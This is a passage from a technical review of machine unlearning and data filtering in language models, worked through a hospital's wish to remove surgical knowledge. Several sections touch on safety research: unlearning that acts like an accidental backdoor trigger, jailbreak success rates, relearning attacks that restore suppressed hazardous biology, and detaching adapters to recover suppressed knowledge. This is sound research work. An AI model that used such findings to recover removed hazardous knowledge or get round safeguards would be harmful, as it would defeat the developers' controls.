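The vectors $z_0$ and $z_T$ hold the scores of the deleted examples before and after unlearning. The weights $\alpha_q$ describe the part of $x_q$ that a combination of deleted examples can reproduce. Unlearning does not change the score of a retained example that has no such part, but if the example consists largely of it, its score changes along with those of the deleted examples.

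In the third result, the developer tries to repair the model by also training on the whole retain set, with the correct answers, until the training settles. The model then agrees with the retrained one on every retained training example. It can still be wrong on a new example, because it lacks the score that the retrained model would have given to the part of that example built from deleted examples. For the hospital, repair could restore the correct answer to every retained exam question and still leave the model wrong on a patient's own question about morning headaches.

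A test that reuses the training questions would miss this failure. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) describes a benchmark that tests retention on the same examples used in training. Models appear to forget and retain well on that benchmark, but they had forgotten too much when tested on a broader set of questions that included related topics, similar sentence forms and shared words.

Dolgova and Stich's main experiment resembles the hospital's problem more than the removal of a whole subject would. They tried to make an image classifier with 100 categories forget half of its training images of couches while keeping the other half. After gradient ascent, accuracy on all test images was 69.6%, only 2.5 points below the retrained model. But accuracy on new images of couches was 31.0%, against 49.6% for the retrained model, and accuracy on the couch images it was supposed to keep was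 66.6%, against 99.7%. Random labelling did less harm. It lowered accuracy by 11.4 points on the couch images to be kept and did not lower it on new ones. The damage to similar images therefore depends on the method as well as on the overlap between what is forgotten and what is kept.

The proofs leave out much that matters in a language model. They assume fixed features, whereas a language model computes its features for each token, and unlearning changes the parameters that compute them. The proofs are for linear and logistic regression, which have one layer and give one output, while a language model has many layers and writes whole answers. The experiments use only images.

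Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), in *GONE*, give a more general but weaker result that covers any model whose internal states vary smoothly with its parameters. If an update Δθ moves the state $z_i$ of one input by $\Delta z_i$, then the state of a second input moves by at least

$$\lVert\Delta z_i\rVert - L\,\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert$$

where L limits how quickly the model's sensitivity to its parameters can change from one state to another. If the two states start close enough together, this number is positive, so the second input must move too. That the state moves does not mean the answer gets worse, and training on the neighbouring facts can hold the answers steady. The more direct evidence comes from Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, who found that retained facts near the forgotten ones also suffer more in language models. They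 responded by giving those vulnerable facts more weight in training. Their targets were mostly facts about named people and things, which are much narrower than a medical specialty.

### When a harmless question contains a forgotten word

Unlearned models can also fail on unrelated questions that happen to mention the forgotten subject. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), Dang, Hoang and colleagues tested models that had unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity. They took questions from the general exam MMLU and changed only one wrong option in each, replacing it with "SARS-CoV-2", the name of the virus that causes Covid-19 and a frequent term in the biology forget set.

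The table gives the accuracy of the model Zephyr before and after several unlearning methods. Adaptive RMU adjusts the distance to the random target to suit the model's original states. NPO is a gentler form of gradient ascent, and DPO trains the model to prefer an answer such as "I don't know". The last column shows the effect of Dang and colleagues' proposed remedy.

| Model | Ordinary questions | With the forgotten term | With the forgotten term, after the remedy |
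|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4% | 59.8% | not applicable |
| RMU | 56.8% | 47.3% | 52.3% |
| Adaptive RMU | 56.7% | 43.3% | 56.6% |
| NPO with a drift penalty | 55.8% | 29.4% | 48.0% |
| DPO with a drift penalty | 53.5% | 24.9% | 56.0% |

The original model did slightly better with the altered option, probably because the name of a virus is easy to rule out in a question about history or law. Every unlearned model did worse, and the DPO model did no better than guessing, although all of them appeared to perform normally on ordinary questions.

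Dang and colleagues compare this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants during training so that a particular word changes the model's behaviour. Unlearning creates such a trigger by accident. A model unlearned with RMU, for example, learns to map individual words from the forget text to the random target point. When one of those words appears in a harmless question, its disturbed state affects the tokens after it. The further RMU pushed the states towards the random point, the worse the models did on the altered questions.

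Their remedy adds a little random noise to the states that the model should preserve on retain text, which makes the model less sensitive to such disturbances. It restored most of the lost accuracy for some methods and about half or less for others. However, models treated this way relearned the forgotten knowledge faster from a few examples.

In a free-text test, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, asked a model unlearned with RMU which pigment makes plants green. It answered correctly, but produced gibberish when a preface mentioning biosecurity came before the question. When they put a hazardous biology question before each MMLU question, the model's accuracy fell from 56.4% to 29.4%. Accuracy fell less, from 56.6% to 43.0%, for a model unlearned with their own method, which pulls the states of forget text towards nearby retained states instead of a random point. Some of each drop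 may be distraction that any unrelated preface would cause.

Patients would often trigger this failure. Someone recovering at home might write, "I had a craniotomy two weeks ago. Can I take ibuprofen for a headache?" The question is about a drug, but it mentions a craniotomy, an operation to open the skull, and that word would be common in a surgical forget set.

Neither group tested a clinical model, where there is reason to expect less damage. Dang and colleagues used ordinary encyclopaedia articles as their retain text, in which hazardous biology terms are rare. Zhang and colleagues retained questions from other medical specialties, which often mention operations, so training would preserve the model's handling of surgical words in at least some contexts. However, the forget set and the retain set would then push the model in opposite directions on the same words, which works against forgetting.

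### Whether the model can rebuild what it lost

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, distinguish knowledge, such as a single fact, from capabilities, which arise when a model combines many pieces of knowledge. A model that has unlearned how to make a particular chemical may still retain enough general chemistry to work out a method, and one that has unlearned a computer attack may rebuild it from basic programming. This argument does not depend on collateral loss, and they do not test it with an experiment.

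The only sure way to prevent such rebuilding is to also remove the knowledge it draws on. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) concludes that removing all high-school chemistry would probably go too far. For surgery, it would mean removing anatomy, physiology and pharmacology, which the hospital's model needs for diagnosis.

Some evidence shows that models can reach removed facts indirectly. Dahal and colleagues trained models to forget facts using only direct questions, then asked questions that needed two or three linked facts, such as which country a film's director comes from. On a scale where 1 means complete forgetting, NPO scored 0.635 on the direct questions and 0.406 on the linked ones. Their own method scored 1.000 on both, so this leakage is not inevitable. But no general principle determines where a film director comes from, so once a method has suppressed the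 few facts that lead to the answer, the model has nothing left to work it out from.

Many surgical facts follow from general principles. In the brain tumour operation, anatomy gives the order of the layers: scalp, skull, the tough membrane under the skull, then brain. The surgeon closes them in reverse. Physiology explains why the surgeon must control swelling, since the skull cannot expand. Neurologists use some of the same drugs to treat swelling from other causes. A model that has learned which areas of the brain control speech can infer why a surgeon might take a longer route to the tumour, or wake the patient to check their speech. A model that has learned how long an antibiotic takes to reach the tissues can infer that the patient should have it before the first cut.

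Other operative facts come from convention or trials, and general knowledge only narrows them down. These include the choice of instrument, the thickness of the thread, the day to remove the stitches and the width of healthy skin to cut away around a melanoma. Removal would work on these facts, which surgeons have to learn in surgical training. The model could still give a reasonable outline of the operation, but not a usable protocol.

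That helps little with procedures patients might try at home, such as draining an abscess. A model with general knowledge of infection can work out that pus has to escape and that antibiotics don't reach a closed pocket of pus well. The simpler the procedure, the more of it follows from knowledge the model must keep, and the more likely a patient is to try it.

Knowledge of anxiety divides in a similar way. The rule that generalised anxiety disorder requires about six months of symptoms is a convention, so a model that has lost it cannot deduce it. But a model that understands how fears fade with repeated safe exposure can get close to describing exposure therapy. If it also knows that sertraline treats depression and that depression and anxiety often occur together, sertraline would be an obvious guess for anxiety.

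The facts from which a model can rebuild forgotten knowledge are often the ones that forgetting damages. *UIPE* (2025) gives the example of a model that has forgotten a patient's diabetes diagnosis but can infer it if it retains the fact that he needs regular insulin injections. The paper observes that facts linked in this way often have similar gradients, so by the calculation above, forgetting one tends to damage the other. A developer can protect the supporting facts, but the model can then use them to infer the target. Letting them go removes knowledge that the model may need. That loss may be acceptable for one patient's records, because the insulin injections are private too, but the facts that support surgery are the general medicine that the hospital wants to keep.

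How much of the removed knowledge a model rebuilds will depend on how well it reasons. Rathi and Radford's models could only guess at medical questions, but the filter had also taken out anatomy and physiology, leaving them little to rebuild from. Zhang and colleagues' model had general medical knowledge but only three billion parameters. A larger model with the same gaps in its surgical knowledge could fill more of them by reasoning, so a removal that worked in the small model might not work in the larger one.

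## The case that a concept hierarchy allows precise removal

For a small enough training step, removing surgical knowledge harms the model's other medical knowledge only to the extent that the forget gradient overlaps with the retain gradient. A developer can calculate that overlap and remove it from the step, a method called gradient projection. Zhang and colleagues combine projection with a hierarchy that ranks medical concepts from basic biology up to surgery. A concept's rank determines how much of the overlap the program removes and how strongly it acts on the words that express the concept. They report a forgetting rate of 82.7% on surgical questions and 88.5% accuracy on the others.

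Surgery shares a great deal of knowledge with other specialties, but medical dictionaries list terms for much of it. For example, a question about a tumour resection contains anatomical, general clinical and surgical terms. A program that can distinguish these terms could remove a model's surgical knowledge while preserving its knowledge of anatomy.

### The model and its adapters

Zhang and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with three billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. They froze its original parameters and trained adapters, which are pairs of small matrices whose product is added to a frozen matrix. For a frozen matrix W, the model uses W + BA, where B has eight columns and A has eight rows, so together they hold far fewer numbers than W. The adapters modify the query, key and value matrices in the last four of the model's 36 layers. These matrices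 control which earlier tokens the model draws on at each point in a text, and what it takes from them.

The paper reports 3.25 million trainable parameters, about 0.1% of the model, with 3.2 million of them in the adapters. The adapter count is at least eight times too high for the set-up the paper describes. Each of the twelve matrices has at most 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, so its adapter has at most 8 × (2,048 + 2,048) = 32,768 parameters, and all twelve adapters have fewer than 400,000 in total. Either the adapters covered more layers or the count is wrong. The paper's conclusion gives a different figure, 3.1% of the model.

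Freezing the original parameters also leaves in place whatever Qwen learned about surgery in its first training. The adapters can only change what the last layers do with that knowledge, and anyone who can detach the adapters gets the old model back. In Ren and colleagues' terms, this is closer to suppression than to removal.

### The four levels

Each level of the hierarchy has two weights. The protection weight, α, sets how much of the overlap with the retain gradient the program subtracts. The removal weight, β, sets how strongly the program acts on the words at that level.

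| Level | Concepts | Protection weight α | Removal weight β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fundamental biomedical | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | General clinical | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 3 | Specific to a specialty | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 4 | Surgical | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Zhang and colleagues found the concepts with MetaMap, a program that matches text to the Unified Medical Language System, a large US thesaurus of medical terms. In a question about a brain tumour operation, "artery" would presumably go to level 1, "fever" to level 2, "glioma" (a type of brain tumour) to level 3 and "craniotomy" to level 4.

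The hospital has the most to lose at level 3, which contains the knowledge of neurologists, cardiologists and other specialists. The model should keep all of this knowledge, but level 3 has a protection weight of only 0.6, and its removal weight is closer to surgery's than to general medicine's.

### One training step

The program divides the surgical questions into blocks and mixes retained questions into each block. The loss counts only the answer tokens.

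1. The program draws a batch of retained questions and a batch of surgical ones, and calculates the gradient of the loss on each, $g_r$ and $g_f$.

2. It subtracts from the forget gradient some or all of the part that points along the retain gradient:

$$g_f^{\perp} = g_f - \alpha\,\frac{g_f\cdot g_r}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2+\epsilon}\,g_r$$

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

3. It flips the sign of the result and combines it with the retain gradient:

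$$g = g_r - \lambda\, g_f^{\perp} + \gamma\,\nabla R$$

Training moves the model's parameters in the direction opposite to g, which lowers the loss on retained questions and raises it on surgical questions. λ again sets the weight of forgetting. R is an extra term, weighted by γ, that the paper says ensures privacy but does not define.

4. It scores each token t by comparing how strongly the two losses depend on the token's embedding, $e_t$:

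$$I(t) = \beta\,\frac{\lVert\nabla_{e_t} L_f\rVert}{\lVert\nabla_{e_t} L_r\rVert+\epsilon}$$

It then multiplies g by 1 + βI. Because β is applied twice, the multiplier differs widely between levels. If a word matters twice as much to the surgical loss as to the retain loss, the multiplier is 3 at level 4 and 1.02 at level 1.

5. It shrinks g if its length exceeds a set limit, adds random noise, and changes the parameters by a small multiple of the result.

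The limit and the noise come from differential privacy, which restricts how much a trained model can reveal about any one training example. In this method, they cover the examples used during unlearning but not the information already stored in the frozen parameters.

### What the projection achieves

The earlier two-parameter example shows why the subtraction helps. With a retain gradient of (1, 0), a forget gradient of (0.6, 0.8) and a step size s of 0.1, one step without projection raises the forget loss by 0.10 and the retain loss by 0.06.

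The dot product of the gradients is 0.6 and the retain gradient has length 1, so the overlapping part is (0.6, 0). Full projection subtracts all of it and leaves (0, 0.8). The step is then (0, 0.08), which does not change the retain loss and raises the forget loss by 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.064.

With the surgical weight of 0.2, the program subtracts only (0.12, 0) and leaves (0.48, 0.8). The step is (0.048, 0.08), which raises the retain loss by 0.048 and the forget loss by 0.6 × 0.048 + 0.8 × 0.08, or about 0.093.

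| Protection weight | Rise in retain loss | Rise in forget loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.060 | 0.100 |
| 0.2 (level 4) | 0.048 | 0.093 |
| 0.6 (level 3) | 0.024 | 0.078 |
| 0.8 (level 2) | 0.012 | 0.071 |
| 1.0 (level 1) | 0 | 0.064 |

In general, projection multiplies the harm to retained text by 1 − α and the forgetting by 1 − α cos²φ, where φ is the angle between the gradients. In the example, cos φ is 0.6, so full projection reduces the forgetting by 36%, which the developer can offset by taking about 1.6 times as many steps. If cos φ were 0.95, full projection would leave only a tenth of the forgetting. The more a surgical question resembles the questions to keep, the less a projected step can reduce the model's ability to answer it.

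A projection weight of 0.2 keeps most of the speed of forgetting but lets through 80% of the harm to retained knowledge. If the parameters ranked as surgical also help the model recognise a brain tumour, projection does little to protect its answers to questions about brain tumours. Ordinary training on retained questions then has to repair the damage.

### What projection cannot protect

The method projects against only the average gradient of the retained batch, which can hide opposite effects on individual questions. Suppose the batch has two questions with gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the forget gradient is (0.6, −0.6). The average retain gradient is (0.5, 0.5), which is orthogonal to the forget gradient, so projection does not change the step. With s = 0.1, the loss on one retained question rises by 0.06 and the loss on the other falls by 0.06.

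Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning*, prove that a small update leaves the loss on every retained example unchanged only if it is at right angles to each example's gradient. Their method therefore projects each update to be at right angles to every gradient in a small retained batch. They added this projection to existing unlearning methods and tested it on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. When a three-billion-parameter Llama model was trained to forget 5% of the authors with SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, adding projection lowered extraction strength, which measures how easily a model reproduces the original answers, from 0.247 to 0.109 on the forgotten authors and raised it from 0.607 to 0.798 on the others. With NPO, projection made the same model slightly worse on the retained authors.

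Their test on a whole subject is closer to the hospital's problem, and there projection made little difference to most methods. The model Zephyr started at 44.5% on hazardous cybersecurity questions and 58.5% on the general exam MMLU. For six of the seven methods, adding projection changed both scores by about two points or less. The seventh, gradient ascent with each token weighted by its own probability, brought both scores down to about 25%, the level of guessing. With projection added, the model scored 55.0% on MMLU but 38.2% on the cybersecurity questions, so projection undid most of the forgetting as well as most of the damage.

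Projection also depends on what the retained batch contains. Zhou and colleagues list the need for a representative retain set as a limitation of their method, and the problem is larger when each batch holds only a handful of questions. If the batch has no question on the early signs of a tumour, that step does not directly protect this knowledge. If an exam labeller filed such a question under surgery, it will never appear in the retained batch.

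Even a fully protected question can get worse, because the calculation ignores the curvature of the loss. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) works out what is left after full projection:

$$\Delta L_r \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,s^2\; g_f^{\perp\top} H_r\, g_f^{\perp}$$

$H_r$ is the table of second derivatives of the retain loss, which describes how the loss's gradient changes as the parameters move. In the example, a second derivative of 1 along the second parameter would add ½ × 0.01 × 0.64 = 0.0032 to the retain loss. This increase is small, and smaller steps reduce it, but unlearning takes many steps and the increases can accumulate.

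The order of operations matters too. Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* that the guarantee applies to the final change in the parameters, so rescaling individual entries after the projection can break it. Suppose the retain gradient is (1, 1) and the projected step is (0.1, −0.1). The retain loss stays the same because the effects of the two entries cancel. If the program then doubles the first entry, the retain loss rises by 0.1. Zhang and colleagues apply their token weights after the projection, then add noise that isn't constrained to be orthogonal to the retain gradient.

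Belieni and colleagues use projection for another purpose, to stop each new removal from disturbing earlier ones. They tested it on a one-billion-parameter Llama model with five successive requests, each to forget two invented authors. Gradient ascent alone cut the model's score for general usefulness from 0.599 to 0.159, while adding projection left it at 0.461. But the model with projection also retained more of what it was meant to forget, correctly predicting 63% of the tokens in the forgotten answers, against 30% without projection. The 30% is low partly because the model without projection had collapsed.

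They also describe a limit on how much a developer can protect. Every protected direction leaves less room for later changes. If the text to forget produces only internal states that the program already protects, the projected gradient is zero and the model forgets nothing. A surgical question that draws only on protected anatomy and physiology would come close to this case.

### What the paper leaves unspecified

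MetaMap assigns levels to words, but the projection needs a level for each parameter, and Zhang and colleagues do not explain how a parameter gets one. A parameter in the last four layers helps process every word, whether it is "artery" or "craniotomy". Their pseudo-code applies the protection weight layer by layer and uses the same symbol for layers and levels. There are four levels and four layers with adapters, so they may have assigned one level to each layer, but they offer no evidence that knowledge lies in the layers in that order.

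The fuller version of their formula applies the projection "for each parameter", which gives a different result. Each parameter's gradient is a single number, so the overlapping part is the whole number, and the formula reduces to (1 − α) times the forget gradient, whatever the retained questions are. The forgetting part of the step would vanish for level 1 parameters and keep 80% of its size for level 4 parameters.

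The paper gives no rule for turning a score for each token into a multiplier for each parameter. It also describes using a sliding window of 32 steps to estimate Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to each parameter, but the update formulas contain no Fisher term. These gaps make the method hard to reproduce. The hierarchy may still be useful, since removing it lowered the forgetting rate from 82.7% to 79.3% and accuracy on other subjects from 88.5% to 83.1%.

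The anxiety experiment raises a further problem because level 4 contains only surgical concepts. The paper does not specify whether anxiety concepts replaced them, or which level it assigned to concepts that anxiety shares with related conditions, such as the drug sertraline. If sertraline were at level 4, the program would try hard to remove knowledge needed for depression, and if it were at level 2, the program would protect part of what it was trying to remove.

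### Editing only the words that mark a disease

Another way to remove knowledge precisely is to change very little of the model. In *Parameter-Efficient Token Embedding Editing for Clinical Class-Level Unlearning*, Ait Hou, Borad and colleagues (2026) removed one disease group from a classifier that predicts from hospital notes which of six groups apply. Their main model was BioClinicalBERT, which has 108 million parameters, and the notes were discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a large collection of US hospital records.

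They scored each token t by how strongly it marks the disease to forget:

$$\text{score}(t) = \log_2\!\left(\frac{P(t\mid\text{forget})}{P(t\mid\text{all})}\right)\times\log\bigl(1+n_f(t)\bigr)$$

The fraction compares the token's frequency in notes on that disease with its frequency in all notes, and $n_f(t)$ is the number of times the token appears in the disease's notes. The first factor is 2 for a word four times as common in those notes as in all notes, and zero for a word such as "patient" that is equally common in both. The second factor keeps very rare words from ranking highest.

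Training could change only the embeddings of the 256 highest-scoring tokens and the final layer that turns the model's internal state into six predictions. Together these contain 201,222 parameters, or 0.19% of the model. On notes about the target disease, training pushed the prediction for that disease towards "absent". On other notes, it kept the predictions for the remaining diseases close to the original model's.

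The measure of success was F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high when a classifier finds most true cases and raises few false alarms. F1 for the target disease fell from 0.47 to 0.0004, and the average for the other diseases was 0.477. Suppressing the disease by changing 21.3 million parameters in the upper layers gave a slightly better average of 0.491. The paper reports the same experiment again in a comparison across hospitals, where the average for the other diseases is 0.504, and does not explain the difference. All results come from single runs.

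Editing word embeddings contributed less to the removal than the paper's title suggests. When Ait Hou and colleagues changed only the embeddings, F1 for the target disease was still 0.276, and editing four times as many tokens did not lower it. Also changing the final layer brought F1 to almost zero. This is unsurprising, since that layer has a separate output for each disease and training can lower the target's output. The paper reports no test of changing the final layer alone.

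A model that generates text has no single output for "surgery" whose score could be lowered. According to the paper, the method does not extend directly to such models because edited embeddings may make their writing less fluent. The edits would also affect every other use of the same word, and "infarction" can refer to a heart attack in one note and a stroke in another.

### Subtracting what related records share

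Wu and colleagues use a hierarchy of records instead of concepts, from the institution down to the section of a report. Their test, MedForget, has 3,840 questions about 64 patients. They trained Lingshu, a seven-billion-parameter medical model that reads images and text, on the answers, then tried to make it forget a quarter of the records at one level.

Their own method, CHIP, compares a record with its siblings, the records that share its parent. To forget a patient, it averages the model's internal states over that patient's examples and subtracts the average over retained patients at the same institution. The subtraction cancels what the patients have in common and leaves a direction particular to the patient being forgotten. CHIP then removes that direction from the parameters of the neurons most active on the forgotten records. This takes a single calculation and no training. The design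 addresses a problem that Davoudi and colleagues observed in their tests, where forgetting some patients degraded the model's knowledge of others with the same condition.

CHIP achieved a modest separation between the patients it was meant to remove and those it was meant to retain. Before unlearning, the model scored about 99 out of 100 on written answers for every patient, on a scale that combines factual accuracy with overlap in wording. After unlearning, it scored 39.0 on the removed patients and 48.1 on the retained ones. At the institution level, the scores were 39.4 and 52.0. On an independent set of medical questions, the score for written answers fell from about 69 to 54 at both levels. The model also still correctly answered more than 90% of multiple-choice questions about the forgotten records.

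Wu and colleagues say that CHIP has the largest gap between forgotten and retained records at every level, but in their own table its gap for report sections is 6.6 points, compared with 10.0 for a method that penalises drift from the original model's predictions.

A developer could try the same subtraction on medical specialties. The siblings of general surgery might be orthopaedics and eye surgery, and the difference might capture what is particular to general surgery. The paper does not test this, and medical knowledge is harder to separate. Each study belongs to exactly one patient, so its siblings are clear, but the facts about a blood thinner belong to surgery, cardiology and family medicine at once.

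### Naming what to keep

Someone has to decide what counts as surgery before a program can remove knowledge of it from a model. Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, avoid this step by listing only what the model should keep. They kept medicine and tried to remove everything else, mainly so that the model could no longer answer harmful requests.

For the forgetting half, the model writes varied text, and training pushes its predictions on that text towards a uniform distribution, in which every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. The text roughly samples the model's knowledge, so nobody has to collect a forget set. The other half is ordinary training on 52,000 medical instructions with answers. When the finished model's predictions on a question are close to uniform, the system returns a fixed refusal.

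The experiments covered two Llama models and two OLMo models with one to seven billion parameters. After forgetting, average accuracy on four medical exams rose from 42.9% to 44.7% for the three-billion-parameter Llama model and fell from 50.6% to 47.5% for the largest OLMo model. One set of jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, originally worked on the same Llama model 18.1% of the time. They worked 0.1% of the time after forgetting and 60.3% of the time after medical training alone.

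General performance dropped sharply. The largest OLMo model fell from 71.3% to 0.4% on school mathematics problems, which is a worry for a clinical model that may have to calculate doses. Performance was partly preserved in other subjects, which tended to be close to medicine, such as health and biology. Sasaki and colleagues found that the model's internal states for questions on these subjects were near those for medical text, which the retained training protects.

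This makes the method a poor fit for the hospital's case, which was not tested. If the hospital chose to keep diagnosis, surgery would be among the subjects most likely to survive, because it would be one of the nearest neighbours of diagnosis. The forgetting was also shallow, since further training on only 400 general examples brought the success rate of harmful requests back to about 40%.

### Better labels for tokens

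Work outside medicine supports the token half of the method by Zhang and colleagues. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) argues that only some words in a passage to be forgotten carry the unwanted information, and that unlearning the others damages the model's general ability. In "the surgeon then opens the dura", for example, lowering the probability of "the" would achieve nothing useful.

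Wu and Zhou (2026) measured the benefit in *Unlearning What Matters*. They hid the nouns in a question or passage and recorded how much the model's probability for each later token changed. A large change suggests that the token depends on the specific subject. They combined this change with the model's uncertainty about each token and unlearned only the 20% of tokens with the highest combined scores.

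Part of their test removed a whole subject, hazardous biology, from the eight-billion-parameter model Qwen-3-8B. The model initially scored 75.9% on the biology questions and 66.3% on MMLU. Applying NPO to every token lowered these scores to 42.6% and 57.1%, while applying it only to the selected tokens lowered them to 40.8% and 61.6%. Selecting tokens therefore roughly halved the loss on MMLU and made the model forget slightly more biology. Both versions still scored well above the 25% expected from guessing. In tests on the invented authors, selecting 60% of the tokens worked little better than unlearning all of them.

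Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026) found in *Learning What to Forget* that true labels for the tokens that carry the facts helped a great deal, but only with a saturated loss, which eases the pressure on a token as its probability falls. They tested a one-billion-parameter Llama model on the invented authors and scored each method by the percentage of knowledge forgotten minus the percentage of retained knowledge lost. Plain gradient ascent with true labels scored only 39.5, and the saturated loss without labels scored 41.5. The saturated loss with true labels scored 86.2.

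They also trained a model to find the labels itself. A small function scores each token from the internal state there, and training alternates between improving the scores and using them to unlearn. A token scores high if the model can forget it without getting worse on the retain set. This method reached 78.1 without external labels. Given one token that carries a fact and one that does not, the learned scores ranked them correctly about 75% of the time, compared with 67% to 68% for the best simple rules.

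Simple rules can still score well on another measure. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) weights tokens by the model's uncertainty and compares the result with a model retrained without the forgotten authors. On the informative tokens, the unlearned model's probabilities differed from the retrained model's by 9.0% on average, compared with 15.9% for gradient ascent and 40.3% for NPO. Yüce and colleagues tested uncertainty weighting with reworded questions and a language model as judge. It scored 39.4, lower than the saturated loss without labels.

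Labeling is easy for invented authors, because a birthplace or a book title is unwanted wherever it appears. In surgery, the same word can be wanted in one question and unwanted in the next. "Dura", the tough membrane under the skull, is a level 1 anatomical term, so its removal weight is 0.1. It is also the answer to a surgical question about what to open after removing a piece of the skull, so a fixed hierarchy would protect a word that training needs to suppress. Learned scores might cope better, because a token's internal state depends on the sentence around it. However, Yüce and colleagues' proof for their approach assumes that the model can forget all the unwanted tokens while barely harming performance on the retain set, which is disputed for surgery.

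## The case for leaving the domain out of the training data

Every method described so far tries to remove some of the surgical knowledge a model has already learned. Data filtering removes the surgical text before training begins, so the model doesn't need a later update to make it worse at surgery, and it has little hidden surgical knowledge for anyone to recover.

Rathi and Radford tested this idea on medical text, though they were concerned with dangerous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons, rather than clinical use. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities even without filtering, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, a closely related field.

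Their definition of medicine covers symptoms, diagnosis, treatments, procedures, drugs, neurology and human physiology, but not cosmetic surgery, pregnancy, psychiatry, psychology or mental illness. The filter therefore removed text about surgery and nearly all the medical knowledge surgeons share with other doctors, but it was meant to keep text about anxiety. The experiment shows what filtering can do when the target is broad, though it repeats neither of the removals that Zhang and colleagues attempted.

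### Sorting the text token by token

Filters usually keep or drop whole documents, which works badly when most documents contain some medical text. Rathi and Radford trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and only about 23% of its documents contained no medical tokens. Their document filter flagged 18% of the documents, but only half the tokens in those were medical. The filter removed the other half too, some of it presumably biology, and left in the medical passages in unflagged documents.

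They therefore labelled individual tokens, using a sparse autoencoder on Google's Gemma 2 9B. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits a model's internal state at each token into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable theme. Other language models described each feature and classified about 600 as medical. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it. The label then spread repeatedly to adjacent tokens on which any medical feature was active, until no more qualified. The aim was to label whole phrases such as "insert the catheter", where the verb is part of the instruction.

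Rathi and Radford used a nine-billion-parameter model to label only a sample of the collection, because running it on all the text would have taken too much compute. They then trained a much smaller classifier on 8.2 million of the labeled tokens. The classifier reads the text in both directions, because a word such as "virus" can belong to medicine or to computing, and the words that show which may come after it. It disagreed with the original labels on about 11% of tokens.

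They then tried two ways of using the labels. Loss masking leaves a medical token in the text but skips the loss there, so the model isn't trained to predict the token but still reads it as context for what follows. Token removal skips the loss and also replaces the token with a placeholder. If "drained the abscess" is labelled in the sentence "The surgeon drained the abscess and the patient went home on Friday", loss masking lets the model read the whole sentence but trains it to predict only the unlabelled words. With token removal, the model never reads the labelled words.

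### What the filtered models lost

Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters from scratch. At 521 million parameters, they varied the strictness of the filter, removing 3% to 50% of all tokens. Whenever document filtering and token filtering left two models equally bad at predicting medical text, the token-filtered model was better at predicting biology. Its training data still included the biology in documents that also contained medical text.

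The exam results cover only the 1.8-billion-parameter models, because smaller ones scored too poorly even without filtering. Models trained with any of the filters scored around chance on MedMCQA and on questions from the US medical licensing exam. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no noticeable effect on scores in other sciences or the humanities.

The paper also expresses the damage as a compute slowdown, the ratio of the compute used to train a filtered model to the compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, the ratio was about 7,000 with token removal and about 30 with document filtering. The compute for a well-proportioned training run grows with roughly the square of the model's size, so token removal left this model about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model with 22 million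 parameters, and document filtering left it about as good as one with about 330 million. Both ratios grew with model size.

The written answers were worse than the exam scores might suggest. Rathi and Radford asked the models common consumer health questions and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 grade the answers. Token filtering reduced correctness about tenfold according to the paper's text, and up to twentyfold according to a figure caption. One filtered model, when asked how adults get botulism, blamed bullying, peer pressure and social media. Another, when asked how to tell a cold from Covid, explained that a cold is a lack of heat. The models wrote these answers fluently and without any sign of doubt, which is more dangerous for a patient than a refusal.

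### How much further training brings the subject back

Further training on a subject can restore knowledge that a model has unlearned. Rathi and Radford compared their filtered models with one that had learned medicine and then gone through RMU. They trained each on medical papers until it matched the unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, the RMU model needed 13 times fewer tokens than the model trained with token removal, 3 times fewer than the loss-masked model, and 1.5 times fewer than the document-filtered one. The RMU model started with about three times the loss of the token-removal model, but most of that gap closed within a few steps. This fits the view that RMU hides knowledge more than it removes it.

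*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested filtering at a larger scale, with models of 6.9 billion parameters. The filter targeted biology that could help someone build a weapon, and it first searched each document for terms from a blocklist. The stricter version dropped every document with two or more matches, about 8% of the collection. In the milder version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the last stage of training and let some back in. The models resisted relearning the material through 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of text about it, more than ten times what the best methods applied after training withstood. O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of unrelated abilities.

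A second test in the same paper trained the models further on ordinary encyclopaedia text, much as a hospital might when adapting a model to its own documents. The filtered models regained none of the forbidden knowledge, but circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal states on unwanted text, quickly stopped working. A hospital that regularly updates an unlearned model on new notes could therefore restore the removed knowledge.

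Filtering is still fairly easy to reverse on purpose. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) repeated the medicine experiment with models of up to about one billion parameters. They filtered out the most medical documents, up to 20% of all tokens, and took one step of gradient ascent on some of these documents after every 50 ordinary training steps. The table gives the results for the largest model. The losses are measured on exam-style questions relative to an unfiltered model, and the last column is the number of tokens from medical papers each model needed to predict such papers as well as the unfiltered one.

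| Method | Rise in loss, medicine | Rise in loss, biology | Tokens to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million |
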